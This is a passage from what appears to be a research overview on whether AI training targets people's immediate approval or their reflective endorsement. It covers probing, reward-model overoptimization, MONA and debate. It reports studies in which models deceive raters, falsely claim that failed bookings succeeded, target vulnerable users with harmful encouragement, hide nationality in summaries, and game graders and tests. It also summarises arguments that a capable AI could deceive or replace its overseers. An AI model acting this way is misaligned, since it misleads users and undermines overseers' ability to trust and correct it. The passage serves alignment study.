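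This comes close to separating approval from endorsement. A user who wrongly thinks a sum comes to 5 may like an assistant that agrees, but she would reject the answer once she had checked it. However, the two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the user's claim is true. A model could produce these results by representing that it is agreeing and that the claim is false, without any concept of what users like. The method also needs a known correct answer, and there is none when Ana asks about her brother.

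### Whose opinion a probe finds

Researchers once hoped to find a model's knowledge without labelling any statements as true. *Contrast-consistent search*, a method from 2022, trains a probe on questions paired with the answers yes and no. Let p⁺ be the probability the probe gives when the answer is yes, and p⁻ the probability when it is no. Training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second asks the probe to be confident.

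Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this formula. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question ends with the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

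In tests on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, label-free probing methods fell to 50% accuracy, or chance, at telling good film reviews from bad when "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the prompts. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

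Farquhar and colleagues warn that these probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. That explanation fits less well with another of their tests, in which a character named Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers questions about companies wrongly. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would give to a new question about a company. Simpler label-free methods mostly found the right answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes an improved method, found that prompts making a model simulate someone could still mislead its probes.

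The activations contained information about both the review and Alice's opinion, so the model had not merged them. Nothing in the methods selected one over the other, so they found whichever was more prominent. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. A search for "what the model considers good" could similarly find what an imagined reader would like, which is the answer a human simulator would give. To find endorsement, researchers need labels that distinguish it from approval.

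### What the grader wants

A model may also distinguish what will score well from what it should do. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about their graders' wishes without special prompting.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) implants in a model the belief that graders prefer double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, then checks which the model uses. A model that treated both preferences as one general notion of what people want would have no reason to favour the graders. The test depends on the model believing the implanted information. In about 26,000 outputs from a model prone to exploiting its graders, automated screening and a manual review found one in which the model considered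 that the information might be fake, though models could have had doubts they didn't write down.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies a similar question using the model's activations. It compares a proxy score, from an evaluator that solutions can fool, with a "gold" score that reflects what the task requires. Among solutions with a proxy score of at least 0.8, those with a gold score below 0.1 count as hacks, and those with a gold score between 0.1 and 0.8 count as honest but narrow. The researchers have the model assess the same solutions at successive stages of training, so any change in a probe's score must come from the model.

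Some researchers look for such distinctions inside reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models rely too much on unstable features, and that these features form a separable pattern that developers can detect and correct without retraining. *BiasReducer* (2026) looks for length, sycophancy and confidence by training chosen dimensions of an added network to represent each of them. Finding them separated in that network therefore doesn't show that the reward model itself represents them separately.

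All of this work concerns what a grader or reward model rates highly, and a better score on the real task isn't the same as something Ana would stand by. The work does make it more plausible that a model can represent an evaluator's taste separately from quality.

### From principles to particular decisions

To predict what Ana would endorse, a model has to connect her general principles with particular messages. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of connection in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each of ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity and rest, they collected 800 short passages interpreting abstract sentences, half of them relevant to the value. They had GPT-4o score every word's relevance from 0 to 6, then trained probes on 90% of the passages.

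The probes also worked on concrete stories. The curiosity probe, for example, should respond when children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, even if the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, probes scored higher on stories and decisions about their own value than on those about the other nine values. Steering a model along a probe's direction changed how relevant it judged a value to be to an event, and which of two actions it chose.

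Steering did not change the models' judgements of abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors", but they mention that the models were already nearly certain about these passages. They had removed such clear-cut cases from the concrete tests, so the difference between the abstract and concrete results may come from how they selected the material.

The probes measure whether a passage relates to a value, not whether anyone favours that value. A story that mocked curiosity might score as high as one that praised it. The steering results are more relevant because they show that a direction learned from general descriptions can affect a particular choice. The study doesn't test whose principles these are, or whether anyone would keep them after reflection.

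### One direction that follows the character

A model can represent separate attitudes without using a separate direction for each. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks. They then trained a probe to find a direction in each model's activations that predicts how strongly the model favours a task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the values inferred from the models' choices at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. In Gemma, pushing one task up and the other down along this direction moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%.

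The direction seems to follow whichever character Gemma is playing. With no character specified, the probe scored completed harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe trained on a separate text-reading model still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the wording alone doesn't easily explain the reversal.

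A model might likewise use a single direction for "good from this person's point of view". That direction would represent Ana's approval when the text describes her tonight, and her endorsement when it describes her after a week of thinking. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites related evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to who seems to be asking.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for even more overlap, reporting one dominant axis for both what is good and what is true. It also finds that steering along this axis makes models invent reasons for their verdict, even when this makes them less accurate. Gilg and colleagues' probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although they had trained it only on task choices. These results are compatible with the separate directions for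 agreement, since a model can have a strong general signal as well as weaker, more specific ones.

Gilg and colleagues studied the models' own choices, not their predictions of people's attitudes. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen. When researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen instead of prompting for it, probes hardly transferred between that character and the default one. They also found several unrelated directions that track preferences.

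### An experiment on approval and endorsement

Nobody seems to have published a probe that separates approval on inspection from reflective endorsement. An experiment would need cases in which the two vary independently, such as four versions of a story in which Ana reads the same harsh draft. She suspects her brother of taking money from the firm but hasn't seen the accounts.

| | The accounts show that he took money | The accounts show that he didn't |
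|---|---|---|
| Ana is angry when she reads the draft | approves now, would endorse it | approves now, would not endorse it |
| Ana is calm when she reads it | disapproves now, would endorse it | disapproves now, would not endorse it |

If all four versions are equally common, a probe that detects approval perfectly will be right about endorsement only half the time. In everyday data, where approval and endorsement might agree in 90% of cases, the same probe would be right about endorsement 90% of the time and could be mistaken for an endorsement probe.

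The labels should come from people, because probes trained on a language model's labels would at best recover that model's concept of endorsement. Participants would rate a result immediately, then receive the missing facts, arguments from both sides and time to think before rating it again. The researchers would vary the order of the arguments across participants and keep only cases where nearly every order led to the same answer.

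Some existing work could help with the cases. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked people to compare answers with short-term or long-term goals in mind, and its results suggest that current models suit immediate preferences better. But a person who briefly considers her long-term goals is still only judging the answer on inspection. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve people's well-being, proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret. These outcomes come closer to showing what people endorse, though people can also regret a decision because of bad luck or a false belief.

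The researchers would first check that the model can predict both attitudes when asked in words. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) builds probes for preferences by subtracting the activations for a rejected answer from those for a chosen one, and the researchers could use the same method. For one probe, "chosen" would mean approved at first sight, and for the other, endorsed after reflection. They should train both on family quarrels and test them on purchases, jobs and medical decisions, since the endorsement probe might otherwise just detect theft. A third probe, trained only on cases where the attitudes agree, would show which attitude a general concept of "good" follows when the two differ.

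In the steering test, the model would answer three questions about each draft: whether Ana will rate it highly tonight, whether she would stand by it after reflection, and whether it is a good message. If the attitudes have separate directions, steering along the endorsement direction should change the second answer but not the first, and steering along the approval direction should do the opposite. The third answer would show which attitude the model's ordinary verdict depends on.

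The researchers could repeat the test on a reward model built from the same pretrained model. The probes might need only a new threshold, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes stayed about as accurate after later training, even though the direction turned by up to 35 degrees. It would be good evidence that the reward model represents what Ana would endorse but doesn't reward it if steering along the approval direction changed the model's scores and steering along the endorsement direction didn't.

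The result would be harder to interpret if models use one direction for whichever point of view is active. Both probes might then have nearly the same weights, and steering along either would change both predictions. The model could still distinguish Ana's attitude tonight from her attitude after a week of thought, but only when the prompt makes clear which one to consider.

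## What happens when predicted approval is optimized hard

Even if a model represents what Ana would endorse, training usually rewards it for what a rater is likely to approve of. Under light training this makes little difference, since people would also endorse most of the answers they like. People disagree about what happens when a developer or a capable AI searches very hard for whatever gets the highest predicted approval.

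In item 20 of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback also learns their errors. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized what the raters reward would kill them.

The argument needs four premises:

1. What people approve of departs from what they would endorse in systematic ways.
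2. A strong optimizer finds cases where the gap is large.
3. It reaches some of those cases by misleading the evaluators or changing them.
4. The resulting harm may be large and impossible to undo.

Someone could accept the first three and still expect nothing worse than bad advice.

### Errors with a pattern

The first premise has the most evidence. Raters in the studies described earlier favoured confident falsehoods they couldn't check, and people rated flattering advice above critical advice.

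However, if an error can be described compactly, a developer might be able to correct it with a simple adjustment. If raters prefer flattery, she can measure how strongly they prefer it and subtract that effect from the scores. This has worked for some errors, but Fein and colleagues could not remove sycophancy from reward models without doing other damage. A developer can also correct only the errors she has noticed, and because she is human too, she probably shares many of the raters' errors.

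The premise doesn't mean that every reward model inherits the errors. Anthropic tested whether one reward model favoured disempowering answers and found that it did not noticeably do so, although picking from at most 32 answers is a fairly weak search. So the size of the gap has to be measured for each reward model.

### One misleading answer in a thousand

A small calculation shows why the strength of the search matters. Suppose an assistant writes n answers to a request and the user gets the one a rater approves of most. Each answer has a value V, which is how good the user would find it on reflection, and a rating error E. The rater's approval is V + E. Before selection, V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

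One answer in 1,000 misleads the rater, who gives it an approval of 10 although its value is −3. The best-liked of 10,000 ordinary answers typically gets an approval of only about 5.4, so a misleading answer practically always gets the highest approval if there is one.

Write mₙ for the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Approval of ordinary answers has twice the variance of V, so the best-liked of them has an expected approval of √2 × mₙ. Half of this is value and half is error, because V and E vary equally. The chance that none of the n answers is misleading is 0.999ⁿ. The expected value of the chosen answer is therefore

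0.999ⁿ × mₙ/√2 − 3 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| Answers to choose from | Approval of the chosen answer | Its value | Its value if no answers were misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 8.01 | −1.05 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | −3.00 | 2.72 |

Value peaks at about 1.37 when there are roughly 60 answers to choose from, and falls below zero at about 540. Approval keeps rising, so a developer who watched only approval would think the assistant was still improving. Spot checks would probably miss the problem too, since a random sample of 100 answers contains no misleading ones about 90% of the time.

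The last column shows that error alone doesn't cause the reversal. Half of what the rater responds to in ordinary answers is error, yet choosing from more of them keeps helping, because the answers with the highest approval still tend to be good. If misleading answers got an approval of 3 instead of 10, the best of 1,000 ordinary answers would beat them almost every time. The outcome therefore depends on how the error is distributed, particularly on whether the answers with the highest approval are bad.

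These figures are invented, and nobody knows how common misleading answers are or how much approval they would get. Human ratings also have a ceiling. A thumbs-up is the most a user can give to either a manipulative answer or a good one, so the two may tie. But reward-model scores have no such ceiling, and experiments show that real reward models can make errors of the harmful kind.

### When the true score starts to fall

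*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when predicted approval is optimized hard, using a large reward model as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then selected or trained for answers that a small model scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored them. The gold scores rose at first and later fell.

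To measure how hard they were optimizing, they used the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which says how far a model has drifted from the original. It averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For choosing the best of n answers it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

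best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimization erodes it. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at d = α/β. Choosing the best of n therefore loses its entire gain at four times the divergence that gave the best result, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

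The gold score could not have fallen if the errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the last column of the table, where value never falls. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gains in the gold score were lost more slowly with larger reward models. Somewhat surprisingly, training a larger assistant against the same reward model did not noticeably widen the gap between the two scores.

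Because the gold model is not a person, the curves show how a reward model departs from the labels it learned from. They don't measure any gap between those labels and what people want, which the researchers describe as a second source of overoptimization. Ana's regret is an example of that gap.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula of the same kind describes methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

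More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score each could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The logarithm itself fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns.

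Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their model resembles the ordinary answers in the worked example because it treats the true values of answers as independent normal draws. Their proof also uses scores that are right on average, given the data. Under these assumptions, stronger optimization eventually stops helping but never makes the expected result worse, so the theory better explains why gains level off than why they reverse.

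Optimization amplifies some flaws in a reward model but not others. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), assistants learned to supply whatever a reward model rewarded but could not verify. Under one reward model they invented specific details, and under another they deflected. Sycophancy persisted but didn't grow. The paper attributes this to the reward models merely failing to detect sycophancy, and conjectures that a reward model that rewarded agreement would make it grow.

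### Raters persuaded of wrong answers

The third premise is that some answers get high approval by misleading people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such answers without anyone intending it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it.

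The story task used two training rewards, one based on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. The programming task rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests available, which resembled how the students checked programs. The table shows changes in approval in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
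|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

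But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training on the story task, the program cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the story. Since neither the model nor the reward models had much basis for telling which answers were correct, training could mainly make the model's arguments more persuasive.

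Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or the tests with people.

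*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that cutting long inputs is common. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. Many raters do lack that time, but the original paper didn't mention the choice and presented the setup as standard practice.

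The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people who could check the answer, and better evidence about training where the reward can't depend on the truth. Ana's request is closer to the second case, because a rater who reads her message doesn't know her brother's side of the quarrel and can only reward a draft for how justified it sounds.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

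A model has more to exploit when it is trained on users' own ratings, because it can learn about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through ordinary safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well in most of the settings. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it learned harmful ways of pleasing users in four kinds of conversation.

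In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, and they could not see that this was false. It agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks and nudged them towards trying it. In that simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model gained approval by changing the users themselves.

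A model can learn such behaviour even when most people wouldn't reward it. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues had only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the others.

A majority doesn't help because a model can gain approval by treating the minority differently. Suppose the 2% give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and the other 98% only to caution. A model that is always cautious gets a thumbs-up 98% of the time, while one that can tell the groups apart gets it every time. A developer would see average approval rise by two points and would receive few complaints. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the targeted model scored about the same as before training.

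The prompts described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise, but the researchers report that the result held without these descriptions. They also found similar harm with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters when every user was easily influenced. No real people took part, because language models generated the users' ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that the smoking scenario was unrealistic. The study shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify vulnerable users if their ratings reward harm, but it can't show how many people rate that way.

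Paid raters are harder to target because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This is a reason to be more cautious about thumbs-up buttons than about hired raters. Another is that user ratings probably made the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o worse.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Most failures of this kind are limited, and people can learn from them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and a user will find out at the airport if a chatbot lied about a flight. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known cases of an AI exploiting its objective are benign and that developers can usually fix the objective.

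The fourth premise is about systems far more capable than these. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that one way to get a high reward is to "deceive, corrupt, or replace" the people who give it. An AI that controlled its own reward signal would no longer need their real approval, and it would have a reason to stop them from taking the signal back. He considers the main source of the danger to be that developers couldn't learn from that failure and try again.

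Marklund and colleagues support part of this with mathematics. They prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes capably enough will cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Similarly, in the worked example, choosing from 60 answers does a lot of good but choosing from 10,000 does harm. A proof of this kind can't establish whether real systems meet its conditions.

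One reason they might not is that training on approval may not produce an AI that pursues approval. Yudkowsky makes this point elsewhere in the essay, using the example of evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their goal. He sees this as another way for things to go wrong. Item 20 therefore describes only one possible failure, in which the AI does maximize what raters reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) similarly advises checking whether each failure came from the objective, what the system learned or how it acted, instead of automatically blaming the objective.

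No experiment described here comes close to testing the fourth premise. It rests on extrapolating from small, correctable failures to an AI that plans far ahead and can act on the world without permission. An AI that sought approval only for each individual step might not fit that description.

### A different failure for each target

Strong optimization can spoil other targets besides approval. Suppose an assistant optimized as hard as it could for each of the four attitudes in Ana's case.

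| Target | Failure | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | literalism | ends the partnership as she ordered, in a way that also bankrupts the firm |
| Revealed preference | compulsion | reminds her of the quarrel every evening, because she writes most when she is angry |
| Approval on inspection | persuasion | writes a draft that makes her feel justified and leaves out what leaving will cost |
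| Reflective endorsement | steering of the reflection | has her talk to her friend before her aunt, so that she ends up sincerely glad she left |

Literalism is usually the easiest to notice. As with the Outcome Pump, Ana would see at once that she hadn't got what she meant. Compulsion can last longer, but people often know they are doing something they would rather stop. Someone who was persuaded may not find out until they learn the missing facts, if they ever do.

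Steering could be the hardest to detect, because Ana would have true beliefs and no regrets, and if asked later, she would say the assistant had served her well. But steering works only where her conclusion depends on how she reflects, so an optimizer would gain little from it in a case like Fred's. It would gain more on questions where the order of the arguments can determine the answer, and a powerful optimizer might look for such questions or create them.

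### Limits on drift

Developers rarely let optimization run unrestrained. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from its original version, with drift again measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It reduced how far the model drifted but did not improve the gold score at any given amount of drift. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

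Stopping early helps if the developer knows when to stop. In the worked example, the best result comes from choosing among about 60 answers, a divergence of about 3.1. The chosen answer is then misleading about 6% of the time.

However, a model can use the same amount of drift in a more harmful way. To get as much approval as possible at a given divergence, it should multiply the original probability of each answer by

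e^(λ × approval)

and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At a divergence of 3.1, λ is about 0.75. This model would give a misleading answer about 51% of the time, and the expected value of its answers would be about −1.2 instead of 1.37. If only one original answer in a billion were misleading, the same limit would reduce the 51% to about 0.2%.

Limiting how far a model can drift from the original protects well against answers that the original would almost never give, but much less against harmful answers that it already gives occasionally, such as flattery. A stricter limit would help with those, but it would also prevent useful changes. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave some of a model's potential unused, and calls averaging several reward models only a partial protection. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, combining reward models from different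 families gave worse answers than making no correction.

### Fresh ratings

Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers the assistant now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

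β × d × ln k

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Going from one round to ten would add about 2.3 × β × d. Retraining can also focus on the reward model's known weaknesses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists this among current remedies, along with accounting for the reward model's uncertainty.

New ratings correct the reward model's mistakes in predicting what raters will approve, but not the raters' own mistakes. In the worked example, the rater gives the misleading answer a 10 and would do so again if asked. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, and the harmful behaviour still became more extreme as training went on.

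Fresh ratings would help more if they came from someone who could check what the first rater couldn't. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, frequent audits with mild penalties improved answer quality, while rare audits with severe penalties barely did, even though the average penalty was the same. A developer with a small budget for careful expert judgement should therefore probably spread it across all of training.

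Replacing people with AI checkers has had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

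### Whether checking is easier than producing

People can often judge work they could not have done themselves, such as code they can run or a soup they can taste. If this holds generally, people could supervise an AI that is much better than them at producing plans. The rerun of the story experiment supports this for one task, since accuracy rose once the model and its reward had access to the text.

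Yudkowsky replies that people can't foresee the consequences of plans that rely on facts they don't know. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who studies the correct design of an air conditioner and still can't see why cold air comes out. He adds that people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were weaker than they are in that domain.

That last claim seems too strong. A mathematician can verify a proof she would never have found, and people can require an AI to choose plans whose safety they can check, though this limits somewhat what it can achieve. But checking gets harder when the answers have been selected for approval. A rater who catches nine in ten ordinary mistakes might catch far fewer of those that survive a search through 10,000 answers, because the search keeps the mistakes he is least able to see.

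How much this matters depends on what the rater has to check. The students who tested programs could run them and still accepted almost half of the trained model's incorrect ones. They might have done better with more time or better tests, but a rater who spent more time on Ana's draft still wouldn't know what her brother will do after reading it.

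## The case for approval as the target

An AI that learns to win high ratings has a reason to influence the people who give them. We could instead target what people would endorse on reflection, but some researchers prefer to keep approval as the target and change what people judge. An overseer would judge what the AI is about to do, rather than a result it shows her afterwards, and ratings the AI might win later wouldn't affect its choice.

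The safety argument for approval is that an AI that does only what Ana approves of now would stop when she objects. If it instead aimed for what she would ultimately endorse, it might act on a mistaken idea of that over her objections.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* describes an AI that estimates, before each action, how its overseer would rate every available action if he considered it at length. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to rate each action himself, because the AI can usually predict his rating.

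Suppose Ana oversees her own assistant, which has three options on the evening of the quarrel. The ratings are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| What the assistant could do | Ana's rating of the action, if she considered it at length tonight | The rating she would give next week, if the assistant had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the harsh message at once | 4 | 5 |
| Draft it, but suggest that she hear her brother's side before sending it | 8 | 7 |
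| Remind her of old grievances all week, then write it | 1 | 9 |

An assistant that plans for later approval compares the ratings in the last column. It spends the week on Ana's grievances, because by the end she will be angry enough to love the message. An approval-directed assistant compares the ratings in the middle column. It can predict that the third plan would earn a 9 next week, but also that Ana would be appalled by it if she considered it tonight. So it drafts the message and suggests that she hear her brother's side.

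Changing Ana's mood wouldn't help the assistant either. Suppose, in an example adapted from one of Christiano's, that she would normally rate praise 5 and a frank question 6, but praise makes her add 2 points to every rating she gives that evening. A system trained on the ratings it receives gets 7 for praising and 6 for asking, so it learns to praise. An approval-directed assistant compares the ratings Ana would give both options in the same mood, either 5 and 6 or 7 and 8, so it asks the question either way. To learn this, it needs Ana to rate some actions it didn't take.

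The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Christiano imagines an AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The AI thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the AI will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, and the AI stays off the bridge.

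Christiano expects errors in such a system to be fairly harmless. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the AI does mediocre work, but it doesn't pursue a distorted goal and hide what it is doing. The overseer can also change his mind later, since the AI has no fixed goal to protect. Still, Christiano wrote that in a high-stakes situation he wouldn't want to use the version that learns approval from examples.

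### Training one step at a time

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, turns a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to all the rewards that follow it:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward for the current step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help:

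rᴵ + rᴬ

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the assistant asks Ana a leading question about her brother's past behaviour, and the question makes her rate its next draft more highly. In ordinary training, that rating makes the assistant more likely to ask such questions. Under MONA, the overseer judges the question before seeing what follows, and a high rating for the draft doesn't make the question more likely.

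Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an AI could gain reward by preparing a trick in one step and using it later.

| Environment | What the AI should do | What ordinary training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | write tests for a program, then write the program | write correct but trivial tests that a bad program can pass |
| Loan applications | summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | hide the nationality in the tone of the summary |
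| Blocks on a grid | push one block into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the task | block the camera with one block, then push both into the hole |

MONA avoided the trick in all three tasks, although in the first two both methods used the same rewards for each step. In the programming task, the AI trained with MONA scored lower on the tests it wrote itself, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back.

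In the loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced scores that were possible only by using nationality, while MONA scored about as high as possible without it. One summary described a Welsh teacher's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant, without giving nationality as a reason.

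The researchers added a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but the monitor seems to have made little difference. In one experiment, they accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

These results show that the method can work when the trick needs more than one step. The researchers designed the environments to reward such tricks, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces them. The language-model tasks had only two steps. In a fourth environment, where two AIs bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the lasting collusion the researchers expected, so they couldn't use that environment to test MONA.

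MONA also depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used that decision as the approval. The AI learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality came back. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing its consequences. This conflicts with proposals to collect feedback after people know the outcome.

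The drawback is that the AI won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which baffled top players during a match in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who took it for a blunder wouldn't have approved. The researchers prove that MONA would lose nothing if the overseer could judge the value of every action perfectly, but no real overseer can. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most such tricks.

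### Helping the overseer judge

Both proposals need an overseer who judges well. One way to help her is *debate*, a method from 2018 in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Debate mainly improves v, the part of the earlier approval function that stands for what the evaluator sees alongside the result. For example, one AI might defend Ana's draft while the other points out the line about her father.

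Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

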